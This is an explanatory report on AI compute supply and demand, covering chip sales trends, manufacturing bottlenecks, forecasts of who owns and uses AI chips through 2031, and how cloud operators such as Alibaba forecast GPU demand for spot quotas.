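Growth in AI chip sales seems to have slowed. Estimates for 2023 cover only Nvidia and Google, whose combined first-quarter sales rose 5.9-fold from 2023 to 2024 and 3.1-fold from 2024 to 2025. A single trend line through both periods gives a rate between the two, which is too high for the years after the boom. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a newer estimate that treats the two periods separately. It found that quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. At the newer rate, sales would grow 16-fold over three years, less than half as much as at the earlier estimate of 3.3-fold a year.

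A forecaster who drops the boom years has less data, and the recent quarters may also be unusual. Epoch AI saw signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant. They could also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet reported any sales of its new Rubin chips by the quarter that ended in July. A trend line fitted to data through July would have missed the $20 billion that Rubin systems brought in the next quarter, according to Tom's Hardware.

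Forecasters also have to distinguish yearly sales from the total stock. Epoch AI estimates that new capacity in 2025 was 2.7 times that of 2024, while the stock tripled. If the stock went from about 7 million H100e to 21 million, roughly 14 million were new. If sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026, they would add 35 million and bring the stock to about 56 million by the end of the year. If they grew 3.3-fold, the stock would reach about 67 million.

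### The growth of the largest AI supercomputers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to individual machines. It gathered public data on about 500 systems, each a group of AI chips on one campus, that operated between 2019 and early 2025. It fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they first came into use. The speed of these leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 2.7. The number of chips and the speed per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year, and each accounted for about half the overall growth. Hardware cost grew 1.9-fold and power needs doubled each year.

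The narrow interval depends on starting the data in 2019. Pilz and colleagues found several systems from 2017 and 2018 that were well above the later trend, but left them out because they had too little data for those years. They think including such systems would probably lower the growth rate for the number of chips. Starting later has the opposite effect. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. That series starts with the launch of Colossus, a record-breaking cluster of Nvidia chips built by Elon Musk's company xAI.

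The supercomputer trend is also a poor measure of total chip production. A company can build a larger machine by moving chips from several sites to one, without changing the world's supply. The data set covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Its growth rate matches Epoch AI's newer rate for chip sales, but the match doesn't confirm either rate.

### A model of the scarcest input

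A bottleneck model starts with how much factories can produce. Suppose the world has enough wafers for 15 million accelerators in a year, enough advanced packaging for 10 million and enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for 9 million. Chipmakers can finish only 9 million. If HBM output rises by 20%, they can finish 10 million, because packaging becomes the limit. Extra wafers would not increase production in either case.

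Dean built a model of this kind in April 2025 for the AI 2027 scenario. He split the growth of AI compute into chip efficiency (speed per unit of silicon area) and production (the total area of AI chips made).

To estimate efficiency gains, he compared the H100 with the Rubin GPU, which he expected to be in wide use three years later. He projected that Rubin would be six times as fast and have 2.4 times as much silicon. Speed per unit of silicon area would therefore rise 2.5-fold over three years, or about 1.35-fold a year, the same as Epoch AI's historical trend. He assumed that the average AI chip would improve at the same pace as Nvidia's best.

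For production, Dean examined the three main inputs.

- **Wafers:** AI accelerators used at most 3% of TSMC's output on its two most advanced processes in 2023. Even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40% by 2027, so he did not expect wafers to hold it back before then.
- **Packaging:** TSMC's capacity had reportedly grown 2.5-fold in 2024, and the company planned growth of 1.6-fold a year through 2026. Dean expected it to beat that plan and double each year.
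- **HBM:** production had also grown 2.5-fold in 2024, and SK hynix projected growth in demand of 1.6-fold. Dean again assumed a doubling.

He then divided the growth in packaging and memory by 1.2, because newer designs are harder to make. Memory makers, for example, were moving from stacks of eight dies to stacks of 12 and 16, and a fault in one layer can ruin the whole stack. This adjustment lowers the growth from twofold to about 1.65-fold a year. Multiplying that by the efficiency gain of 1.35 gives total growth of about 2.25-fold a year.

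| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip area made (millions of H100-sized chips) | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Speed per area (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| H100e made (millions) | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Stock at end of year (millions of H100e) | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |

Dean put the stock in March 2025 at 10 million H100e, close to the 9.6 million that Epoch AI's later table gives for the same date. If the stock grew 2.25-fold a year, it would reach 93 million by the end of 2027. His table reaches 100 million instead, mainly because he raised efficiency in 2027 from the trend value of 2.2 to 2.4. He expected AI companies to automate part of chip design by then and to produce a wave of chips specialised for running models. Without this increase, output in 2027 would be 55 million H100e instead of 60 million. Most of the production model doesn't depend on the AI 2027 scenario,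 but this adjustment relies on the scenario's predictions about AI progress.

The next table shows how sensitive the forecast is to the growth of packaging and memory. It changes only that growth, starting from Dean's figures for 2024 and keeping his efficiency gains and his division by 1.2.

| Yearly growth of packaging and HBM | Growth after dividing by 1.2 | H100e made in 2027 | Stock at end of 2027 |
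|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (suppliers' figures) | 1.33-fold | 31 million | 65 million |
| 2-fold (Dean's assumption) | 1.65-fold | 59 million | 103 million |
| 2.5-fold (pace of 2024) | 2.08-fold | 119 million | 181 million |

The total differs almost threefold depending on whether the forecast uses the suppliers' own figures or the pace they had just achieved, and Dean had no firm data for choosing a value between them. His two adjustments nearly cancel out. If packaging and memory grew 1.6-fold a year and manufacturing became no harder, the stock would reach 96 million H100e, very close to his forecast, so in practice he predicted that the suppliers would do roughly what they had said.

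### What limited production in 2025

Dean assumed that packaging and memory would limit chip production. In 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much of each input AI chips had actually used. It compared the 2025 needs of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon with world supply, using different evidence for each supply figure.

Epoch AI estimated how many wafers TSMC made by dividing its revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers. At $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers. TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's capacity for such chips, so the world total was about 445,000. Epoch AI's figures for TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers are 4% to 13% higher than those of the research firm SemiAnalysis, depending on the quarter.

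TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI took analysts' estimates for the end of each year and drew a straight line between them. By those estimates, capacity rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. For HBM, Epoch AI used the memory maker Micron's estimates of the world market, which were $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

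To estimate demand, Epoch AI multiplied its chip counts by the silicon, packaging and memory in each chip, allowing for units that fail during manufacture. It added Nvidia's and AMD's unsold inventory, since those chips had used up supply too. It also shifted demand back in time, because factories make a chip's parts weeks or months before the finished chip is sold. Because many of these inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI ran the calculation thousands of times, each time picking a random value for each input from its plausible range. It reports the median result and the range that contains 90% of the results.

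The four designers used over 90% of the world's packaging and HBM in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers (11% in a later version). Epoch AI concluded that packaging and memory were the main limits on production that year.

The evidence of a shortage is stronger for packaging than for memory. Epoch AI measured packaging use against the capacity of TSMC's lines, so a share above 90% means the lines were nearly full. It measured memory use against what the memory makers sold. Few products other than accelerators need HBM, so AI chips would account for most HBM sales even if the makers had idle production lines. The makers' order books are better evidence of a memory shortage. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reports that all three large producers say they have already sold most of their supply for 2026.

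The results for single quarters are less reliable than those for the year. For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* leaves about 38% of HBM unassigned in the last quarter of 2024. That fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before US export controls, but an error in the model could also explain the gap. The same page describes all three inputs as tight since 2023, so the low share for wafers does not mean they were plentiful.

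### Projections to 2030

Forecasts for 2030 depend heavily on whether a new bottleneck appears. Dean expected wafers to become the limit after 2027, slowing the growth of chip production from 1.65-fold a year to about 1.25-fold. If efficiency kept improving at 1.35-fold a year, his model would give a stock of about 660 million H100e at the end of 2030, compared with about 1.2 billion if production growth did not slow. Extending Epoch AI's recent trend of 2.5-fold growth from the same starting point would give nearly 1.6 billion.

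Other long-range forecasts count gigawatts of power instead of chips. The compute forecast in Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's future in AI, projects that AI data centres will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to around 370 by 2031. It cites an earlier projection of 435 gigawatts by 2030 from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. Europe 2031's figure is lower because it forecasts that yearly growth will slow from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold, mainly due to a shortage of ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines.

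The forecast includes a check against the number of those machines. It assumes about 700 will exist by 2031, building on an estimate by the chip researcher Dylan Patel. If they made only AI chips from 2026 onwards, they could supply 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI compute. The projected growth of 340 gigawatts would take 39% to 44% of their output. That is physically possible, but AI chips used only about 12% of advanced logic wafers in 2025, so phone and PC makers would have to give up a large part of their supply, or at least most of its growth.

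Pilz and colleagues forecast the size of only the largest single machine. In March 2025 that was Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts of power. If the trends they measured continue, the leading system in June 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. They consider the chips and the money achievable. Supplying the power would be harder, since 9 gigawatts is the output of nine nuclear reactors and no existing industrial site uses that much. Companies could avoid needing so much power in one place by spreading a training job across several sites.

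Power needs rise more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips do more work per watt. In Dean's forecast, the stock of compute grows 25-fold from 2023 to 2027, while its power needs grow about 12-fold, from 5 gigawatts to 62. He expected about 50 of those gigawatts to be in the United States, around 3.5% of the country's generating capacity. So far, companies have kept finding larger grid connections for single sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

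### Which input will run short next?

Researchers in 2026 disagree about what will limit AI compute next. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, argues that chip production now limits AI compute because demand has exceeded many manufacturers' forecasts.

Memory may be the tightest input, because memory makers' order books are sold out and Counterpoint expects the main new memory plants to open only in 2028. Software could change this by reducing the memory AI needs. The Economist reports that Google presented an algorithm that does so, TurboQuant, in March 2026, and that memory makers' share prices fell briefly. But an operator that needs less memory for each user can serve more users with the same chips, so the saving may not reduce orders for HBM.

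According to Longport, Patel instead sees clean rooms, the dust-free halls where factories process wafers, as the biggest bottleneck in wafer production this year and next. He thinks the limit may later move to chipmaking equipment. A shortage of clean rooms would help explain why memory and logic were both scarce in 2026, since both need them. It also fits with the Europe 2031 forecast, in which EUV machines limit growth around the end of the decade, because chipmakers can build clean rooms in a few years but still need the machines to fill them.

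If power is the next limit, as Pilz and colleagues expect for the largest sites, delivered chips that nobody has switched on will be an earlier warning than a fall in chip sales. Amazon kept buying racks in 2026 while some of its sites had no electricity to run them, so its power shortage did not reduce Nvidia's sales. Forecasts based on chip sales would overstate the compute in use until customers ran out of storage space or money and cut their orders.

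## Who owns and uses AI compute now, and how are their future shares forecast?

At the end of 2025, five American hyperscalers owned about 71% of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rented almost all the chips they used from cloud companies. In April 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of who owns AI compute, and in September it published estimates of who uses it. Forecasts of future shares start from similar data but depend much more on judgements about who will spend the most.

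### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides the chips sold since 2022 among the hyperscalers, a few other companies and Chinese customers. Google has the most, about 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), or roughly a quarter of the world total. Its own TPUs account for about 3.7 million of that, and Nvidia chips for most of the rest. Meta has about 2.3 million H100e, a fifth of which comes from AMD chips. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, has about 850,000, and xAI has about 550,000. Chinese companies together have just over 5% of the world total, or roughly a million.

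Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers' share of AI compute (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle combined) rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. A newsletter summary from Epoch AI gives lower figures, about 60% and two-thirds, but nearly the same rise. These estimates stop at the end of 2025, so they leave out many of the chips in use by late 2026.

Epoch AI has since estimated that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. China's official Nvidia purchases since 2022 total about 400,000 H100e. Most of the smuggled chips seem to have passed through server makers and small Asian cloud companies, which the original count lists under "Other". Counting these chips as China's would raise its share from 5% to between 7% and 13%.

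### How Epoch AI assigns sales to owners

Nvidia doesn't publish what each customer buys, but it discloses roughly how much of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers. Their share was usually about half in 2024 and 2025, though the group of customers included varies by quarter. Epoch AI takes "large cloud service providers" to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and "hyperscalers" to mean those four plus Meta.

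Financial analysts' estimates help divide that revenue among the companies. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, which Epoch AI converts to about 21% of data-centre revenue. Epoch AI then allows for discounts. If hyperscalers buy half of Nvidia's chips at 10% off, the average price is 95% of the full price, so a dollar from a hyperscaler buys about 6% more chips than it would at the average price.

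Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025, including 400,000 sold officially to China. Microsoft's 21% share of the rest comes to about 2.8 million H100e, after adding a few percent for its discount.

For 2025, Epoch AI had few new analyst estimates, so it looked for shares that fitted both Nvidia's disclosures and the companies' capital spending. It raised Meta's share from about 11% to about 13%. At 11%, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's budget during an AI boom, which Epoch AI found implausible.

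Other chips are easier to assign to owners. Epoch AI credits all TPUs to Google, all Trainium chips to Amazon and all Huawei chips to China. Its estimate for CoreWeave is among the most reliable because CoreWeave publishes its power capacity and has disclosed its number of GPUs. As a check, Epoch AI multiplied its estimate of CoreWeave's fleet by typical rental prices and got revenue of $4.9 billion for 2025, close to the actual $5.1 billion.

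### Where the ownership estimates are weakest

Oracle's purchases are the hardest to estimate among the hyperscalers. Epoch AI had one analyst figure for 2024, from the research firm Omdia, and inferred mainly from Oracle's capital spending that the company accounted for 7–8% of Nvidia's sales in 2025. The *Financial Times* reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia chips for a site in Abilene, Texas, but that is about twice what that many chips and their networking would normally cost, so press reports did not settle the question.

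The AMD estimates also depend on Omdia, which attributed about half of the units of AMD's main AI chip in 2024 to Meta. Epoch AI considers this estimate high and uses a range of 30% to 60% for Meta's share in 2025.

A larger gap is that Epoch AI lists roughly one quarter of Nvidia compute under "Other". That is more than 3 million H100e, which exceeds Meta's entire fleet. Dozens of small cloud companies probably own most of it, and government-supported projects own some. Nobody has published a full breakdown.

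Even the firmer figures are only loose measures of ownership. Epoch AI credits some jointly owned data centres to the technology company alone, and it assigns chips to the country where their owner has its headquarters, even if the chips are elsewhere. It also warns that two companies' ranges can overlap even when it is fairly certain which owns more, because the same error can affect both estimates. For example, if Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI thinks, Microsoft and Meta both own more.

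Google's lead depends partly on how compute is measured. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up 50% of world capacity by speed in mid-2026, but about 73% by Epoch AI's index of capacity for running AI agents. All other chips, including TPUs, therefore made up about a quarter of capacity by that index, compared with half by speed. Google's share would probably be smaller by the index, since most of its compute is in TPUs, though its newest TPU alone accounted for about 14%.

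### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's user estimates cover five developers and count all the compute available to them for research, training and running models, whether or not it is in use. Epoch AI (2026) chose these five because it believes they had the most compute in 2025 and 2026. It has not yet covered Chinese developers. The table gives the estimates for the end of 2025. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.

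| Developer | H100e (median) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own disclosure of 1.9 gigawatts |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's fleet and an estimate of DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of 1.4 gigawatts |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's fleet and analysts' estimates of the lab's share |
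| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Capacity of its operating data centres |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives SpaceXAI a slightly higher median of 635,000, with a range of 587,000 to 787,000.

To convert OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts into H100 equivalents (H100e), Epoch AI needs to know the mix of chips. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and network, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. A GB200, from the Blackwell generation, draws about 2,090 watts but is 2.53 times as fast, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100e.

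OpenAI does not disclose its mix of chips, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix as those Nvidia had sold a few months earlier. For the end of 2025, that gives about three chips of the H100's generation for every two Blackwells, which works out to 945 H100e per megawatt. Multiplying by 1,900 megawatts gives 1.8 million H100e. The full model, which also includes older chips and a 10% chance that OpenAI's power figure covers cooling and other building needs, gives a median of 1.74 million.

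A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the power estimate. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because OpenAI disclosed them for specific dates, whereas annual spending doesn't show how much compute the company had at the end of the year.

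The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. Its 1.4 gigawatts comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for investors, and OpenAI had a reason to make a rival look small. By the memo's figures, Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, yet it reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute in 2025. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it because it uses many Trainium chips. As some independent support, Epoch AI found Trainium chips equivalent to about 470,000 H100s at one Amazon campus in Indiana, apparently all or mostly for Anthropic, which also rents many chips elsewhere.

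The size of OpenAI's lead over Anthropic also depends on how compute is counted. Cloud companies run both developers' models for their own customers. Anthropic pays for this compute but OpenAI doesn't, and Epoch AI includes it in Anthropic's total but probably not in OpenAI's. It makes up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total and could increase OpenAI's by up to 25%. By the published medians, OpenAI has about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic. Excluding this compute for both would raise the ratio to 1.6, and including it for both could raise it to 1.8.

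### Why owners and users differ

Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 69% were running, because installation takes time. Of the 3.4 million H100e in operation, Epoch AI assigns about 46% to Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab. The rest went to cloud customers and Google's other products. Epoch AI says the 46% figure involves "significant guesswork" and could plausibly be between 32% and 67%. That range would give DeepMind 1.1 million to 2.3 million H100e even if every other input were exact, so it is unclear whether DeepMind or OpenAI had more.

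In 2025, OpenAI rented AI chips mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rented them mainly from Amazon and Google. Estimates of chip ownership count these chips as belonging to the cloud companies, which also decide what happens to the chips when a contract ends.

AI companies also rent compute from their rivals. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 (about 280,000 H100e) and part of the newer Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. By the middle of the year, SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e, of which roughly 1.1 million remained for its own AI lab. Google's rental of 110,000 SpaceX GPUs, due to start in October, would take about another 280,000 H100e.

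The gap between owners and renters may narrow because Anthropic has begun to buy chips. It ordered $21 billion of Google's latest TPUs through Broadcom, and Epoch AI inferred a delivery target of one gigawatt for 2026, or roughly 600,000 chips. At about 2.3 H100 equivalents (H100e) each, those chips would total 1.4 million H100e, more than CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025. Epoch AI currently assigns every TPU to Google, and would have to change that once Anthropic owned some.

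### From spending plans to shares in 2027

Dean's forecast for AI 2027, published in April 2025, also treats owners and users separately. He estimated how much compute each large owner would add in 2025 by taking the owner's announced capital spending, estimating how much of it would go to AI servers, and dividing that amount by the cost of one H100e.

| Owner | Announced spending for 2025 | Share for AI servers, 2024 | Share assumed for 2025 | Forecast gain in H100e |
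|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $80 billion | 55% | 70% | 2.4 million |
| Google | $75 billion | 42% | 58% | 2.2 million |
| Amazon | $100 billion | 33% | 48% | 2.2 million |
| Meta | $65 billion | 50% | 54% | 1.6 million |

Only the announced spending comes directly from the companies. Dean chose the 2025 server shares himself and assumed that Microsoft's cost per H100e would fall from $39,000 to $23,000 in a year. If Microsoft's server share had stayed at 55% and its cost had fallen only to $30,000, the same budget would have bought about 1.5 million H100e instead of 2.4 million.

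His totals also leave little for smaller buyers. He forecast that these four companies and xAI would add 9.7 million H100e in 2025, including 1.3 million for xAI. He expected the world to make 11 million that year, which would leave about 1.3 million for everyone else, including Oracle, CoreWeave and China. By his figures, they had 1.75 million left for them in 2024.

Dean had no announced company budgets for 2027 to work from, so he judged which companies would have the revenue and incentive to expand. The next table shows the resulting shares of the world's stock of AI compute. Amazon's starting share is what remains after subtracting the others.

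| Owner | End of 2024 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 13% | 18% |
| Google | 21% | 18% |
| Amazon | 16% | 18% |
| Meta | 12% | 9% |
| xAI | 2% | 9% |
| Leading AI developer (own data centres) | 0% | 6% |
| Other US owners | 18% | 9% |
| China's four largest technology companies | 9% | 8% |
| Rest of the world | 9% | 5% |

The forecast changes in share are larger for users than for owners. Dean assumed, for illustration, that OpenAI would lead, with its share of world compute rising from 5% to 20%. Anthropic's rises from 4% to 11%. Google's share for developing AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) rises from 6% to 16%, because he expected Google to devote 90% of its fleet to that work instead of about 30%. That would leave little for cloud customers such as Anthropic. Dean expected xAI to use only its own chips,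 yet he gave it 12% as a user, which conflicts with the 9% the table lists for it as an owner.

A developer's compute is the world stock multiplied by the developer's share, so the two growth rates multiply as well. Dean expected the stock to grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading developer's share 1.5-fold, so the leader's compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year. Over three years, the stock would grow 11-fold and the leader's compute 39-fold. Elsewhere in the same forecast, he puts the share's growth at 1.4-fold a year, which would make the leader's three-year growth 31-fold. He estimated that OpenAI had 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024. Three years of growth from there would give it 18 million H100e at the higher rate or 14 million at the lower one.

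### Why a rising share has a limit

A developer's compute cannot grow faster than the world's total forever, because its share cannot exceed 100%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) argues that frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models, still have room to expand. It estimates that the five largest together used less than half of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%.

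The user estimates published in September support this. The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million H100e were running worldwide, and the five used 38% of them. If chips take six months, only about 12 million were running, Google's and Meta's working fleets were also smaller, and the five used about 47%.

Epoch AI illustrates the limit with two developers that together use 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their total every year while the world's triples. Their share grows by a third each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. The time to reach 80% is the logarithm of the total rise in share, here fourfold, divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

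World growth has been slower than in this illustration, at 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The table shows the effect of the different growth rates.

| Case | Developers' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Years for a share to rise from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's illustration | 4-fold | 3-fold | 4.8 |
| Same developers, world growth to mid-2026 | 4-fold | 2.6-fold | 3.2 |
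| Dean's rates for the leading developer | 3.4-fold | 2.25-fold | 3.4 |

Slower growth in chip supply therefore makes the largest developers reach the limit sooner and slows their growth afterwards, when they can grow only as fast as the world stock.

The limit may also be well below 80%. Long contracts already commit much of the remaining compute, and Meta and Google use many chips to choose posts and advertisements, which is very profitable. If other users kept half the world's compute, the two developers in Epoch AI's illustration would reach the limit after about three years instead of almost five. They could try to buy out existing users, as Anthropic did at Colossus 1, but they would probably have to pay more each time.

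Dean and Epoch AI agree about the near future. If OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share, 15–20% at the end of 2025, grew by a third each year, it would reach 27–36% by the end of 2027. Dean forecasts 31%. But his forecast stops then, when the five developers in the previous table of users would have about 65% of world compute. After that, a rising share could multiply their combined compute by at most about 1.5, even if it reached 100%.

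Sustaining fourfold growth after that would require chip production to accelerate. Epoch AI calculates that capital spending on AI would have to more than double every year, even as chips of the same speed become cheaper. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027, even doubling it each year would take it to $8 trillion in 2030, almost 8% of current world output. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Without that speedup, it still does not expect progress to stop, because constant spending would keep adding chips for years and developers could still improve their methods.

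Hutcheson's study of Anthropic's expansion, *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes that money does not seem to be the immediate obstacle. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than it spent on compute in all of 2025. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. Spending growth does not translate directly into chips. Newer chips offer more computing per dollar, but rents rose in 2026, so some of the extra money may have paid for higher prices.

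### Shares by region

Europe 2031 forecasts regional shares in gigawatts, and its estimates for each region have a different basis.

| Region | Share in 2031 | Approximate gigawatts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | just under 70% | 255 | What remains after the other three |
| China | 15% | 56 | Epoch AI's ownership data and a forecast by the AI Futures Project |
| Rest of the world | 11% | 41 | Judgement, supported by announced projects |
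| Europe | slightly above 5% | 21 | A list of existing and announced data centres |

The European forecast is the most detailed. The forecasters listed AI data centres of at least 10 megawatts and assumed that developers would build most of those announced. They forecast that Europe's share will rise from about 5% today to 8% in 2028, then fall because other regions build faster. France would have 37% of European capacity in 2031. Some announced projects will probably fail, but the list may also omit projects that companies have kept private.

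For the rest of the world, Europe 2031 cites large projects in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. These total almost 24 gigawatts, so another 17 would have to come from elsewhere to meet the forecast. Any shortfall would raise the American share, which the forecasters calculated as the remainder.

China's share of the world's AI compute is much larger in gigawatts than in computing speed because its chips use more power for the same work. It now has about 11% by power and 5% by speed, measured in H100e. If that efficiency gap stayed the same, a 15% share of power in 2031 would be about 7% of H100e. Dean, who counts in H100e but includes chips that Chinese users rent or smuggle, expected China to use about 13% of the world's compute at the end of 2027. He expected the main change to be in how China uses its compute, with 90% going to a unified national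 effort to develop AGI.

Europe 2031 also combines location with ownership. Its list for Europe covers sites located there, including a Microsoft data centre in Norway, while its starting figure for China covers chips that Chinese companies own. European companies control much less compute than Europe's 5% suggests. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* cites an Oxford University count of AI computing hubs in which American companies run 87, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. That count is distorted too, because it gives small and huge hubs equal weight. It gives China about 30% of the world's hubs, six times its share of H100e.

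In an alternative scenario, European governments push for a 15% share of the world's AI compute by 2031. Europe 2031 assumes this would not increase the world's total, because chip factories are already working close to capacity. About nine of Europe's ten extra percentage points would have to come from the United States, and the rest from other regions.

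## How do cloud operators forecast demand and set accelerator quotas?

A cloud operator has to serve high-priority customers whenever they ask for accelerators, so it can offer only the remaining chips as spot capacity. It forecasts high-priority demand and sets the quota for spot users from what it expects to have left. If the quota is too low, chips sit idle while spot jobs queue, and if it is too high, the operator has to evict spot jobs, meaning stop them before they finish. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, built a system called GFS to manage this trade-off in its own GPU clusters and presented it at ASPLOS, a computing conference, in March 2026.

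### How forecasting models use past demand

An hourly record of GPU use is a time series, a list of measurements in time order. Duan and colleagues name ARIMA, Prophet and LSTM as models that others have used to forecast demand for cloud computing.

ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) predicts the next value from the most recent ones. It usually works with hourly changes instead of levels. It multiplies the latest changes and its own latest errors by weights fitted to past data. If a customer's use rose by 20 GPUs in the last hour and the fitted weight is 0.5, the model predicts a further rise of 10 GPUs, before adjusting for past errors.

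Prophet, a forecasting tool Facebook released in 2017, adds together a trend whose slope can change, patterns that repeat every day, week or year, and adjustments for holidays. It suits a customer whose demand follows the office calendar better than one whose demand depends on a few huge jobs.

An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a neural network that processes the series one step at a time and carries a memory forward. During training, it learns how much of the old memory to keep at each step and how much new information to add. It can find patterns that nobody specified in advance, but it still has trouble with sudden changes. *Short-Term Load Forecasting for AI-Data Center* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2025) used an LSTM and two other networks to predict the power draw of a 448-GPU cluster 90 seconds ahead. The predictions followed the general level well but lagged behind actual values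 around spikes.

A much simpler model, DLinear, separates the trend from the rest of the series and forecasts each part as a weighted sum of past values. *A Physics-Aware Framework for Short-Term GPU Power Forecasting of AI Data Centers* (AlShaikh Saleh, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) adds equations for heat flow to DLinear to predict GPU power 5 to 80 minutes ahead. The resulting model's average squared error was 1% to 39% lower than that of the other models tested, including several transformers, the type of network behind current language models. GFS similarly separates trend from cycle, but it forecasts how many GPUs customers will request, which can differ from power use because a GPU assigned to a job may draw little power.

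### Why one number is not enough

Suppose an operator with 1,000 GPUs expects high-priority customers to need 750 and offers the other 250 to spot users. If the forecast is as likely to be too low as too high, high-priority demand will exceed 750 about half the time, and the operator may then have to evict spot jobs. Even an accurate forecast of average demand therefore gives a poor quota.

The operator also needs to know how far demand might rise above the average. A probabilistic forecast shows this by giving a range of outcomes and their probabilities. GFS assumes that demand follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, which is defined by its mean and standard deviation, a measure of spread. Under this assumption, the 95% quantile, the level that demand stays below 95% of the time, is the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations.

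Evictions annoy users and cost the operator money. Alibaba cannot charge for a spot job that it evicts before the job's guaranteed period ends. Duan and colleagues found that, without a forecast of high-priority demand, spot quotas exceeded what the cluster could support by 41.2% at busy times.

### How GFS forecasts each tenant

OrgLinear, the forecasting model in GFS, makes a separate forecast for each tenant (an organisation that shares the cluster). Tenants' habits differ enough to justify this. The four tenants that Duan and colleagues examined closely were all busiest between 10:00 and midnight, but one used 35.7% fewer GPUs at weekends, while another had no weekend dip.

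OrgLinear first separates each tenant's past use into a trend, which is a moving average, and a cycle, which is what remains after subtracting the trend. Suppose a tenant used 260, 280, 330 and 290 GPUs in the four quarters of a day. The day's average is 290, so the cycle is −30, −10, +40 and 0. If the average rises to 295 the next day and the cycle repeats, the forecast for the third quarter is 335.

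The model then adds the hour, the weekday, whether the day is a holiday, and business attributes such as the tenant's cluster and GPU model. It turns each of these into a short list of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers to reflect how each hour or GPU model relates to demand.

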